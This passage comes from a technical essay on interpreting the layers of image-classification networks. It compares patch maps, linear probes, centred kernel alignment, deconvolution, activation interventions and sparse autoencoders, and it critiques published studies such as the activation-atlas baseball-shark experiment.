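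Animation is another option. Rauber and colleagues decided against it because viewers struggle to follow many moving points. *dtour* (2026) presents a program that lets the user steer through a sequence of flat views, and applies it to UMAP layouts of three million paper abstracts from four language models. The overall arrangement of topics was much the same in all four. The same program also helps to check a single layout. In data on mouse brain cells, UMAP split one cell type into two distant clusters, but the cells stayed together throughout a tour of the first eight principal components. (The split could still exist in components that the tour left out.)

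### A series of maps for one network

Hoyt and Owen's longest series uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing in ten classes. The network was a ResNet-50 that started from weights trained on ImageNet. They mapped the test images after each of its sixteen blocks, with one point per image. Their layer numbers go up to 177.

| Layer | What the t-SNE maps show |
|---|---|
| 17 | trousers, and to a lesser extent bags, already stand apart |
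| 49 | bags still form two widely separated clusters |
| 69 | sandals have separated from the other footwear |
| 91 | the two clusters of bags have joined |
| 101 | sneakers and ankle boots have separated |
| 173 | T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts finally separate, and the bags form one cluster |

The order agrees with the network's mistakes. The network classified 987 of 1000 trousers and 983 of 1000 bags correctly, but only 768 of 1000 shirts. It confused shirts with T-shirts, coats, pullovers and dresses. The exact layer numbers are less reliable, because the maps are about ten layers apart and come from a single seed.

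The two clusters of bags were purses with raised handles and a mixture of clutches and satchels. To check this without t-SNE, Hoyt and Owen found the direction along which the vectors of bags vary most and drew a histogram of the bags' positions along it. The histogram had two clear peaks by layer 27, and in the last block the peaks nearly touched. The pictures at its two ends still showed different kinds of bag, so the network had weakened the distinction but not lost it. For sandals, the histograms had two peaks in the middle layers, one for flat sandals and one for high heels, although the maps had never shown two groups. A series of maps can therefore fail to show a grouping, or make one seem to fade more than it does.

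Hoyt and Owen's second series follows a 15-layer VGG network trained from random weights on CIFAR-10. In their numbering, the classes were still mixed at layer 18, groups began to form by layer 30, and cats and dogs remained connected at layer 56, just before the output. They cite ImageNet pretraining as a reason the clothing classes separated so early in the other network, but the two series also used different images and network designs.

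### Linear probes

A linear probe measures how easily a simple classifier can read a set of labels from a layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained one for each layer while leaving the network itself unchanged. From an activation vector $h$, the probe computes class probabilities

$$f(h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

where training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The network's own last layer has the same form, so a low error on new images means that the classes are already in a form which that last step could use.

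Alain and Bengio placed probes after all sixteen blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They pooled each channel over all positions to keep the probes small, which left one number per channel.

| Channels | Blocks | Probe error after the first of these blocks | After the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 512 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 1024 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 2048 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

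The error falls at every block except one. Deeper probes have more input features, which alone could produce this trend. But 0.53 of the total fall of 0.63 occurs between blocks with the same number of channels, so depth matters too. In Inception v3 the trend was almost as regular. Each probe there used 1000 randomly chosen outputs from its layer, and the layers had between 4000 and 426,320 outputs. Alain and Bengio acknowledge that this sampling favours the smaller layers.

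Probes suit patches because a patch vector has only a few hundred entries and the labels can be surfaces or parts instead of classes. The test patches should come from photographs that weren't used to train the probe. Probes also avoid the rescaling problem that affects distances. If a channel's values double, halving the probe's weights for that channel gives the same predictions, at least when training doesn't penalize large weights.

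Probe results, like hit rates, should be compared with those from an untrained network. In a small network for handwritten digits, random weights alone reduced the probe error from 8% to 2%, and most of the improvement came from the first ReLU. A falling error means that information about the classes is easier to extract from later layers, not that those layers contain more of it. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can keep or lose the information in that layer but cannot add to it.

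A layer with a high error can still be important. In Hoyt and Owen's CIFAR-10 network, probe accuracy at layer 2 was far below its final level. Yet when they used Shapley values to divide the credit for the final accuracy among the layers, layer 2 got the largest share.

Probes and maps can give different results for the same network. Probe accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images hardly rose after layer 30, while the classes continued to separate in the maps up to the last layer. Both results can be correct. If two classes differ slightly but reliably along one axis and vary widely along many others, a probe can separate them perfectly by putting a large weight on that axis, even though the nearest neighbours of each point still come from both classes.

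### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers directly and needs no labels. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it as a way to compare networks. Let the rows of $X$ be the activation vectors of $n$ patches in one layer, and the rows of $Y$ the vectors of the matching patches in another. After subtracting the mean of every column, the linear version is

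$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An equivalent calculation takes the dot product of every pair of patches in the first layer, does the same in the second, and computes the cosine between the two long lists. The score is 1 when the lists are proportional. The layers may have different numbers of channels, and rotating the axes of either makes no difference.

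Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random weights, which earlier measures had failed to do. They also found that networks trained on different datasets have similar early layers but not similar late ones. The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes CKA as one of the most widely used measures of its kind.

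Stretching individual axes changes the score, and Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear change gives the same score to all layers with at least as many independent channels as examples. This is a serious problem for whole images, but not for 50,000 patches with 512 channels each. They also argued that scale carries information, since networks trained from different initial weights develop similar large principal components. The lengths of the axes may therefore be less accidental than the rescaling argument alone suggests.

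A drawback is that two layers can contain the same features and still get a low score. Suppose two layers each represent fur and brightness, with equal variance and no correlation between them. One layer has ten copies of its fur channel, the other has ten copies of its brightness channel, and the next layer's weights for the copies are a tenth as large, so the copying doesn't change the output. The CKA between the two layers is 20/101, or 0.20, and with a hundred copies it is 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero, and that copying alone is enough to cause this. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari and colleagues (2023) changed the CKA values of networks with little effect on what the networks do.

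Small samples cause the opposite error. For two layers of independent random noise with $p$ channels each, the formula gives about

$$\frac{p}{n+p}$$

With 512 channels, that is 0.51 for 500 patches and 0.01 for 50,000. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that CKA can be spuriously high when there are many features and few samples. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses a corrected version of CKA that is near zero when two layers agree no more than chance. The correction makes each term of the ratio unbiased, but not the ratio itself. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey, 2026) shows that CKA has no unbiased estimator and proposes a related distance that has one.

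The more important limit for patch maps is that linear CKA depends mostly on the large-scale arrangement of the patches, while t-SNE depends on near neighbours, so two layers can have a high CKA score and still give a patch different neighbours. Replacing the dot product with a narrow Gaussian similarity makes CKA more local. In tests for *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a narrow Gaussian version needed 30,000 images to give stable scores, compared with 10,000 for linear CKA, and depended more on which images were sampled. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for another local variant, which counts only pairs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both layers.

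Different measures can also lead to different conclusions. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt note in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that popular measures disagree even about whether networks that differ only in their starting weights learn similar representations. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) studied networks that process sequences and found that CKA values grouped them by architecture. A low score between VGG-16 and AlexNet might therefore reflect their architectures as much as what they learned.

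Neighbour overlap, used earlier to compare two distances, is the measure that best matches a patch map. Here it compares a patch's $k$ nearest neighbours in each layer, over the matched positions. The overlap is easier to interpret than a CKA score, but both need a baseline from untrained networks.

### Working back from a layer to the pixels

Yu and colleagues wrote before probes or CKA were used to compare layers and networks. Their patch maps show only VGG-16, and they compared it with AlexNet using images reconstructed from each layer and a count of zeros.

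The reconstructions come from the back-projection method of Zeiler and Fergus, called deconvolution. It starts with all the activations of one layer and undoes the network's operations in reverse order:

1. To reverse a convolution, the program places a copy of each filter at every position, multiplied by the filter's activation there, and adds up the overlapping copies.
2. To reverse a ReLU, it sets the negative values in the result to zero.
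3. To reverse max pooling, it puts each pooled value back where the maximum was and fills the rest of the window with zeros. This requires a record of those places from the forward pass.

It treats a fully connected layer as a convolution whose filters cover the whole feature map.

The toy layer with three filters shows the first step. Patch P has the activation vector (3, 0, 0), so the program places only $3F_1$, and every row of the reconstruction is −3, 0, 3. This is an edge with the lighter side on the right, as in the patch. Patch S, the brighter copy of P, has the same vector, so it gets the same reconstruction.

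Yu and colleagues followed five photographs through VGG-16 and found that deeper layers kept less of each picture, until only a few parts remained. In a photograph of a mousetrap, only the head of a mouse was left. They then compared VGG-16 with AlexNet on four photographs and found that AlexNet's last convolutional layer kept more of the background, which they say often disturbed its prediction. They concluded that VGG-16 is better at removing unrelated information.

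Pooling makes such reconstructions hard to interpret. Suppose a window of four positions has activations 0, 0.9, 0 and 0 for one photograph and 0, 0, 0.9 and 0 for another. The pooled value is 0.9 for both, so the activations after pooling don't distinguish the photographs. The reconstructions still differ because the program puts the 0.9 back in the position it recorded for each photograph. Some of the detail in a reconstruction therefore comes from the recorded positions, not the layer.

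The four pooling layers before c5_3 in VGG-16 produce 1,505,280 values and record a place for each, while c5_3 itself has only 100,352 activations. AlexNet has two pooling layers before its last convolutional layer and fewer than a tenth as many recorded places. It also builds the final image from copies of filters 11 pixels wide, while VGG-16 uses filters 3 pixels wide. These differences alone should make AlexNet's reconstructions coarser, and it is difficult to say how much of the extra background they explain.

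Another weakness is that the second step keeps any positive value in the reconstruction, even if the filter was inactive at that position in the original photograph. A reconstructed feature map can therefore contain activity that the real one did not have.

The word "unrelated" needs a definition too. A mouse is not part of a mousetrap, but Yu and colleagues count its head as discriminative because mice and mousetraps often appear together. Background can be useful in the same way, as water is for "sandbar". If whatever disappears from the reconstruction counts as unrelated, the conclusion is true by definition. A fairer test would measure what share of each reconstruction's total squared brightness lies inside ImageNet's boxes around the labelled objects. Over thousands of photographs, this would at least show whether the four examples are typical.

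### Counting the zeros

For the second comparison, Yu and colleagues measured sparsity, the proportion of a layer's activations that are exactly zero, over the ImageNet validation set. Sparsity generally rose with depth in both networks but dropped at each pooling layer. Max pooling causes this drop because a pooled value is zero only if every activation in its window is zero. If 80% of activations were zero independently, and each window held four activations, only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the pooled values would be zero.

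The high layers of VGG-16 were sparser than those of AlexNet. Yu and colleagues took this as further evidence that VGG-16 represents images better and removes unrelated information, and they repeated the claim in the 2016 version. Sparsity has an advantage over distance here because rescaling a channel leaves its zeros unchanged. It was also measured on a whole validation set rather than a few examples.

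But we can't tell from the number of zeros what information a layer has discarded. A filter that never responds adds zeros without removing any information. A hundred such filters in a layer of 512 would account for almost 20 percentage points of sparsity. Layers of different widths can also differ in sparsity but have the same number of active filters. A layer with 512 filters and 90% zeros has about 51 active filters at an average position, and so does a layer with 256 filters and 80% zeros. The last convolutional layer has 512 filters in VGG-16 and 256 in AlexNet, so the sparser network doesn't necessarily describe a patch with fewer active filters.

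If the claim about background is right, zeros should be more common outside the object's box than inside it, and the difference should be larger in VGG-16. If the zeros are spread evenly over object and background, the higher total is not evidence for that claim.

A clear difference between the two networks would not show that depth caused it, because they also differ in their filters, number of pooling layers and training procedure. Simonyan and Zisserman's series of networks would be a better basis for comparing depths, although anyone using it would have to retrain the shallower networks.

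Patches allow a more direct test of how background affects each network's activations. The analyst pastes a picture of each object onto several backgrounds and records the activation vector at the object's centre in both networks. With channels standardised, let $d_b$ be the average distance between vectors for the same object on different backgrounds, and $d_o$ the average distance for different objects on the same background. If $d_b/d_o$ were 0.3 in VGG-16 and 0.6 in AlexNet, background would affect VGG-16's vectors half as much as AlexNet's, relative to the effect of the object. AlexNet's field in this layer is only 151 pixels wide, narrower than VGG-16's, so the analyst should keep the pasted region the same size in pixels for both networks and repeat the test with untrained copies.

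## Testing whether the network uses a grouping

Two activation vectors can be close together and still produce very different class scores. Suppose changing the background moves an object's vector a third as far as changing the object does. Later layers may respond strongly to that smaller movement and hardly at all to most of the larger one. Distances within a layer don't show how later layers respond, so the analyst has to change something in the photograph or the layer and measure the effect on the output.

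### What the next layer responds to

A filter in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activation vector, with weights $w$. (A three-by-three filter does this at nine positions and adds the nine results.) If two patches have vectors $x$ and $y$, their contributions to the sum differ by

$$w\cdot(x-y)=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x-y\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the difference $x-y$. A patch map reflects only $\lVert x-y\rVert$. If the difference is at right angles to the weights, the filter's sum stays the same however far apart the patches are.

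For example, suppose three patches have activations A = (9, 1), B = (9, 3) and C = (3, 1). B is A's nearest neighbour, at a distance of 2, and C is 6 away. But a filter in the next layer with weights (0, 1) and a constant of −1 has the same output for A and C after the ReLU, 0, and an output of 2 for B.

The formula also limits how much the responses to two patches can differ when their vectors are close. Two patches with identical vectors make identical contributions to every later sum. But Bergam and colleagues showed with their impostor data that even a nearest neighbour can be almost as far away as all the other points.

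In VGG-16, a vector at c4_1 enters 4608 sums in the next layer, from 512 filters at nine positions each, so every direction in the layer probably affects at least one of them. It is much more plausible that a direction hardly affects any class score, since each of the eight later layers with weights can weaken its effect. A linear probe doesn't show whether the network uses a grouping either, because it only shows that a classifier could read a label from the layer.

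### Changing the image or the layer

Changing the photograph is the most natural test because the network then processes an image in the ordinary way, but it is hard to change one property without changing others. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a bird's belly that is plain in one and striped in the other. Someone who edits real photographs needs a comparison edit of similar size, because painting stripes on a belly also changes its brightness and adds edges.

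Swapping activation vectors inside the layer tests a patch map more directly. The program replaces the activation vector of a patch in the group with that of a near neighbour from another photograph, then runs the rest of the network. It repeats this with the vector of a random patch. If the neighbour's vector changes the class scores by 0.1 on average and the random one changes them by 2, later layers respond to the neighbours in nearly the same way. If the changes are 1.8 and 2, the closeness has little effect on the later layers' output. At c4_1 it is better to swap a block of positions at once, because the surrounding positions cover most of the same pixels and could compensate for a single replaced vector.

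Removing a direction tests whether the network depends on what a group has in common. The analyst needs a direction $u$ for the group, for example the mean vector of the fur patches minus the mean of all other patches, scaled to length one. The program then sets every vector to the average along that direction:

$$h'=h-\big((h-\mu)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean vector of the sample. With $h=(5,2)$, $\mu=(1,1)$ and $u=(1,0)$, the result is $(1,2)$, so the second coordinate is unchanged. Adding a multiple of $u$ instead strengthens or weakens the property. Lampinen and colleagues similarly pushed activations along a feature's direction until the outputs of their small networks changed.

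Suppose removing the fur direction lowers the scores of dog classes by 3 on average and those of vehicle classes by 0.1, while removing random directions lowers both by 0.1. The network then very probably uses the fur direction to recognise dogs. However, random directions usually carry less variance, so removing one changes the vectors less. A fairer control also includes directions from other groups and changes the vectors by the same amount each time.

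The effect is best measured on the scores before softmax, because probabilities near 1 barely change when the scores do. With two classes, a raw-score lead of 10 gives a probability of 0.99995, and a lead of 8 still gives 0.9997.

Interventions inside a layer can also mislead. The altered vector may have negative entries, which a ReLU layer never produces, and a large effect may then show only that the network behaves oddly on impossible input. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that methods which swap part of a layer's activity between inputs can create "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that Makelov and colleagues' definition counts even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and that the cases found in practice came from how they trained and evaluated the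 method. Whichever side is right, one can guard against the most serious errors by keeping the changes within the range that real patches cover and confirming the result with edited photographs.

### The baseball and the shark

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* contains the best-known case of a map that led to such a test. Carter and colleagues drew an atlas to compare two classes, "grey whale" and "great white shark". They set each activation's horizontal position to the difference between its estimated contributions to the two class scores, and used t-SNE only for the vertical positions.

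One image on the shark side seemed to combine the red stitching of a baseball with a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. The same kind of image appeared in the atlas of mixed5b, the last layer before the class scores, when the atlas showed only the activations that support "great white shark". There it also supported all sorts of balls, most of all "baseball". In an earlier comparison of snorkels with scuba divers, the network similarly seemed to recognise air tanks with its detectors for steam locomotives.

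Carter and colleagues then pasted a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top class changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the top class became "baseball". They also pasted noodles next to a frying pan to try to change the class to "wok", but this worked less well. A weaker effect was to be expected, because the noodle images had been nearer the middle in the comparison between frying pan and wok.

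They repeated the test with ten such pictures, each on 1000 training photographs of the original class. The pictures changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two in five photographs, and in about half when the program could choose the best corner and the most effective size. They also compared each picture with a patch of random noise, to check that it didn't work merely by covering evidence for the original class.

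The result is good evidence that a person can use these atlases to predict what the network will do. It's weaker evidence about closeness on a map, because the prediction came mainly from the estimated contributions to the classes and from recognising a baseball in a synthetic image. Carter and colleagues also say that not every comparison of classes yields such a picture, that they tested only one network, and that patches made by optimisation are far more effective.

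Random noise is a weak control because it doesn't look like any object. Pasting in unrelated objects, such as teapots and shoes, would show whether baseballs have a special connection with sharks. The control also needs the same choice of corners and sizes as the baseball patches. If a useless picture succeeded in 10% of photographs at each corner, and the corners were independent, at least one of the four corners would succeed in 34% of photographs. The text doesn't give a success rate for the noise patches, so a reader can't subtract it from the two in five.

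The experiment also does not show that the shared activation in mixed5b causes the change. To test that, one could paste in the baseball, remove the suspected direction from the activations at the positions the baseball covers, and see whether the answer returns to "grey whale". This would be fairly easy in mixed5b, where the class scores are a linear function of the activations, so one can calculate each contribution exactly.

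### Two clusters for every digit

Rauber and colleagues used a map to improve a network's input. On their SVHN maps, each digit formed two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark backgrounds. They supposed that this difference was unnecessary for recognising digits and that removing it from the images would help.

They slightly blurred a greyscale copy of each photograph and applied the Sobel operator, which measures how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel. The operator's left-to-right part gives 4 for a patch whose three rows are all 0, 0, 1 and −4 for a patch whose rows are all 1, 1, 0. Its top-to-bottom part gives 0 for both. The steepness is the length of the vector formed by the two parts, which is 4 for both patches, so the result is the same whichever side of the edge is lighter.

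They then trained networks of the same two designs on the edge images:

| Network | Accuracy on original images | Gain in accuracy | Gain in neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | 77.38% | 3.96 points (1030 images) | 9.06 points |
| convolutional | 93.76% | 0.65 points (169 images) | 1.43 points |

The double clusters disappeared from the new maps. Rauber and colleagues say the convolutional network gained less because it had less room to improve and because its own filters can already do much the same as the edge operator. The lack of room explains only part of the gap, since the edge images removed about 18% of the errors in the fully connected network and 10% in the convolutional one. With one accuracy per network, it is also hard to know how much of the 0.65-point gain would remain after training from another random start.

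This experiment tests the training data more than the layer that had shown the double clusters, because both networks were trained from scratch and nothing in that layer was changed. The edge images also lack colour and gradual changes of lighting, and either difference might explain some of the gain. A closer test of the hypothesis would be to train a network on ordinary greyscale photographs, with a random half turned into negatives.

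The original convolutional network shows that a large distance between clusters can have little effect on classification. It classified nearly 94% of the test images correctly, so it must have given the same answer for most light threes and dark threes, although they were in separate clusters. One unit in its last hidden layer, number 460, responded mainly to threes on light backgrounds. The output for "three" can add contributions from units like this one and from units that respond to threes on dark backgrounds. Running the trained network on negatives of its test photographs would show whether both sets of units work equally well.

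### Several features in one patch

A patch map gives each patch one position, but a patch often contains several things. A patch showing a dog behind a wire fence contains both fur and wire. The map may put it among the fur patches, among the fences or somewhere between them, but wherever it goes, its neighbours will suggest only part of what the layer has recorded.

A map also can't show combinations of features that are missing from the sample. Just 20 features, each either present or absent, can combine in 1,048,576 ways, more than the million vectors behind the activation atlas. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that an atlas doesn't really help people think about new combinations of directions.

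Some filters respond to unrelated things. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) examines one in the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, channel 1660, which responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. On a patch map, clocks and cauliflowers could still be far apart because they differ in many other channels, and the map would then not show that they share this one.

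To find such channels, Hesse and colleagues estimated, for each class, how much every channel in the preceding layer contributed to the channel in question. They then calculated the cosine between the lists of contributions for two classes. If two dog breeds activate a channel because of the same kind of fur, their lists should be similar. For clocks and cauliflowers, the cosine was 0.47, just under the cutoff of 0.5.

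They then split the channel into two copies, removing from each the connections that mattered mainly for the other class. A third copy subtracts what the two share, so that the next step still receives the original value. Averaged over all the channels below the cutoff in that layer, each copy kept its activation for its own class (114% and 125% of the original) and nearly lost it for the other (−9% and −21%). This is a proof of concept for pairs of classes in one late layer. Class labels would be a poor guide to what needs splitting in early layers, where filters respond to lines and textures.

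One explanation for such channels is superposition. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, describe it as representing distinct features by directions that are not at right angles, in a space with fewer dimensions than there are features. This works when few features occur together. Three features can share two channels if their directions are 120° apart:

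$$d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

(The negative entries mean that these are activations before the layer's ReLU.) Suppose the next layer has one filter along each direction. If only the first feature is present, the activation vector is $d_1$, and the filters give 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are present together, the filters give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both register at half strength. If all three are present, the vector is zero and the information about them is lost. As long as features rarely occur together, the layer can represent three of them in two channels with little loss.

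Channels can have several uses even without superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that this sometimes happens by accident, and that it also happens when a layer has enough dimensions for its features but the features don't line up with the axes. Rotating the axes would then be enough to separate the features, but this can't work with superposition because there are more features than axes.

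### Splitting a vector with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a list that is usually much longer than the number of channels. For a vector $x$, it computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

where each $z_i$ is the strength of one feature and $d_i$ is its direction. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the directions to make

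$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

small over many vectors. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second keeps most of the strengths at zero, and a larger $\lambda$ means fewer active features. (The directions need a fixed length, or some equivalent rule, since otherwise the strengths could shrink while the directions grew.)

The second term is necessary because the same vector can be written in many ways when the list of directions is long. In the example of superposition, $(2,0)$ equals $2d_1$, but it also equals $3d_1+d_2+d_3$, because the three directions add up to zero. The strengths sum to 2 in the first version and 5 in the second, so training favours the first, which uses a single feature. The patch with the dog and the fence would ideally get one feature for fur and one for wire, and a map could then be coloured by either.

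In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, the network used for the activation atlas. She took ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favouring those with large activations, because most positions show backgrounds and activate the layer weakly. In the two deepest layers, the autoencoders had eight times as many features as the layers had channels.

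Researchers had already identified units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves of particular orientations, but some orientations seemed to have no unit. Gorton tested her features on artificial curves and found several that responded to the missing orientations, which the network had represented in combinations of units. A unit in mixed3b that preferred boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

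One unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder. When she raised $\lambda$, the third feature's maximum activation fell and those of the other two rose. This fits her suspicion, but it also means that the number of features found depends on a setting the analyst chooses.

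Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and gives examples rather than a systematic count. She didn't test whether the new features affect the class scores. InceptionV1 runs filters of different sizes in parallel branches. For the two deepest layers, she had trained each autoencoder on a single branch, and later experiments showed that many features are spread over several branches. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), gives more examples and says an overview of the whole network is still missing.

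### Results and criticism from vision transformers

Most recent studies apply sparse autoencoders to vision transformers, which work on a grid of square patches. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained them on the vectors of single patches and argued that explanations should be testable by controlled experiments. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) agrees that a feature's top examples can look coherent even if the feature has no influence on the model's behaviour. More encouragingly, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reported that such features can reliably steer the output of an image generator.

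Patches in a transformer exchange information, so a feature may be active in a place that doesn't contain its cause. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations back to the parts of the image responsible for them. A "roaring face" feature depended on eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Inserting the traced patches into images switched features on or off more effectively than inserting the patches with the highest activations. In a convolutional network, the cause must lie within the receptive field, but at c5_3 cropping a patch to its centre can still hide it.

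Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, looked at features that are active on nearly the same patches but have different meanings, such as one for the presence of a pattern and one for its density. Top examples can't tell these apart. So they changed the strength of one feature by a factor $\gamma$, which moves the patch's vector along that feature's direction:

$$h'=h+(\gamma-1)\,z_k\,d_k$$

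A second network then turned the altered vectors back into a picture. This formula adds only the change to the original vector, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors don't affect the result. In one example, the top images suggested pale tail feathers but also birds in flight. Strengthening the feature only made the tail whiter.

To score the explanations, they asked a language model which of two new images would activate a feature more. With one vision model and one set of bird photographs, the language model was right 66.3% of the time after seeing top examples, 73.0% when it also saw images with low activation, and 74.8% when it saw the altered pictures too. The altered pictures raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight such settings and lowered it by 0.7 in the other. The low-activation images helped more and take almost no effort to add. Anyone printing a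 group from a patch map could include a row of patches that fell just outside it.

The interventions were unreliable. Changing a patch feature moved its measured activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Gu and colleagues also steered features of the summary vector, which represents the whole image, by changing many patch features at once, and these moved in the intended direction 87.0% of the time. Some of the failures may come from the network that draws the pictures, but a method for confirming what a feature means should be more reliable.

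An autoencoder can reconstruct patch vectors well without learning understandable features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on patch vectors for 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. The reconstructions explained 89% to 99% of the variance. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from captions of image regions, then use that description to predict the feature's activations on other images. The average correlation with the true activations was between 0.02 and 0.43. Several other interpretability scores were also poor, and most of the scores didn't agree with one another.

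The captions may be part of the problem, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, because a caption leaves out much of what a region looks like. In a survey of 16 people, their score did correlate with human performance (0.62), but this result is based on 14 images and two features, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

Klotz and colleagues list three ways in which features can fail to match human concepts. An autoencoder may split one concept over several features, such as "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. It may represent some cases with a specialised feature instead of the general one, so that a fur feature does not activate on poodles. It may also merge things that usually occur together into one feature.

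Klotz and colleagues address this by matching sets of features to attributes that people have labelled, then checking whether the matched features respond when only that attribute changes. Of the measures they compared, only theirs reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. They recommend a moderate number of features, because autoencoders with more features matched the labels better but often responded less well to the changes. For a layer of VGG-16, a few thousand features would be a sensible starting point, with an untrained autoencoder as a control. It is also worth passing the reconstructed vectors to the next layer to see how much classification accuracy they preserve.

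### Groups that fail outside the sample

Describing a layer by its groups replaces thousands of vectors with a few kinds. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested what such simplifications miss. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in long strings with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the model uses. One method kept only the few directions with the most variation, and another replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.

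On strings with familiar arrangements of brackets, four dimensions were enough for the simplified model to make nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original stayed almost perfect, but the simplified models often disagreed with it. The simplified vectors kept coarse properties, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer ones that the model needed for new arrangements. A property with little variance can matter a great deal, as the hard feature did in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues.

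A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues made the model use only the most relevant earlier bracket, it did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. In models trained on Java code, simplifying one component left 75% of the predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in other programming languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no clear drop, so the problem doesn't arise with every kind of new input.

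These models process brackets and code, and nobody has shown that groups of image patches fail in the same way, but the experiment is easy to copy. The analyst replaces every activation vector at c4_1 with the average of its group, runs the rest of VGG-16, and counts how often the top class stays the same. The analyst should form the groups from one set of photographs and test them on other images, including some unlike the sample, such as drawings or pictures taken at night. If the top class stays the same for 90% of ordinary photographs but only 40% of drawings, the groups describe how the layer handles photographs but leave out something the network needs for drawings. As a baseline for both figures, the analyst repeats the test with random groups of the same sizes.
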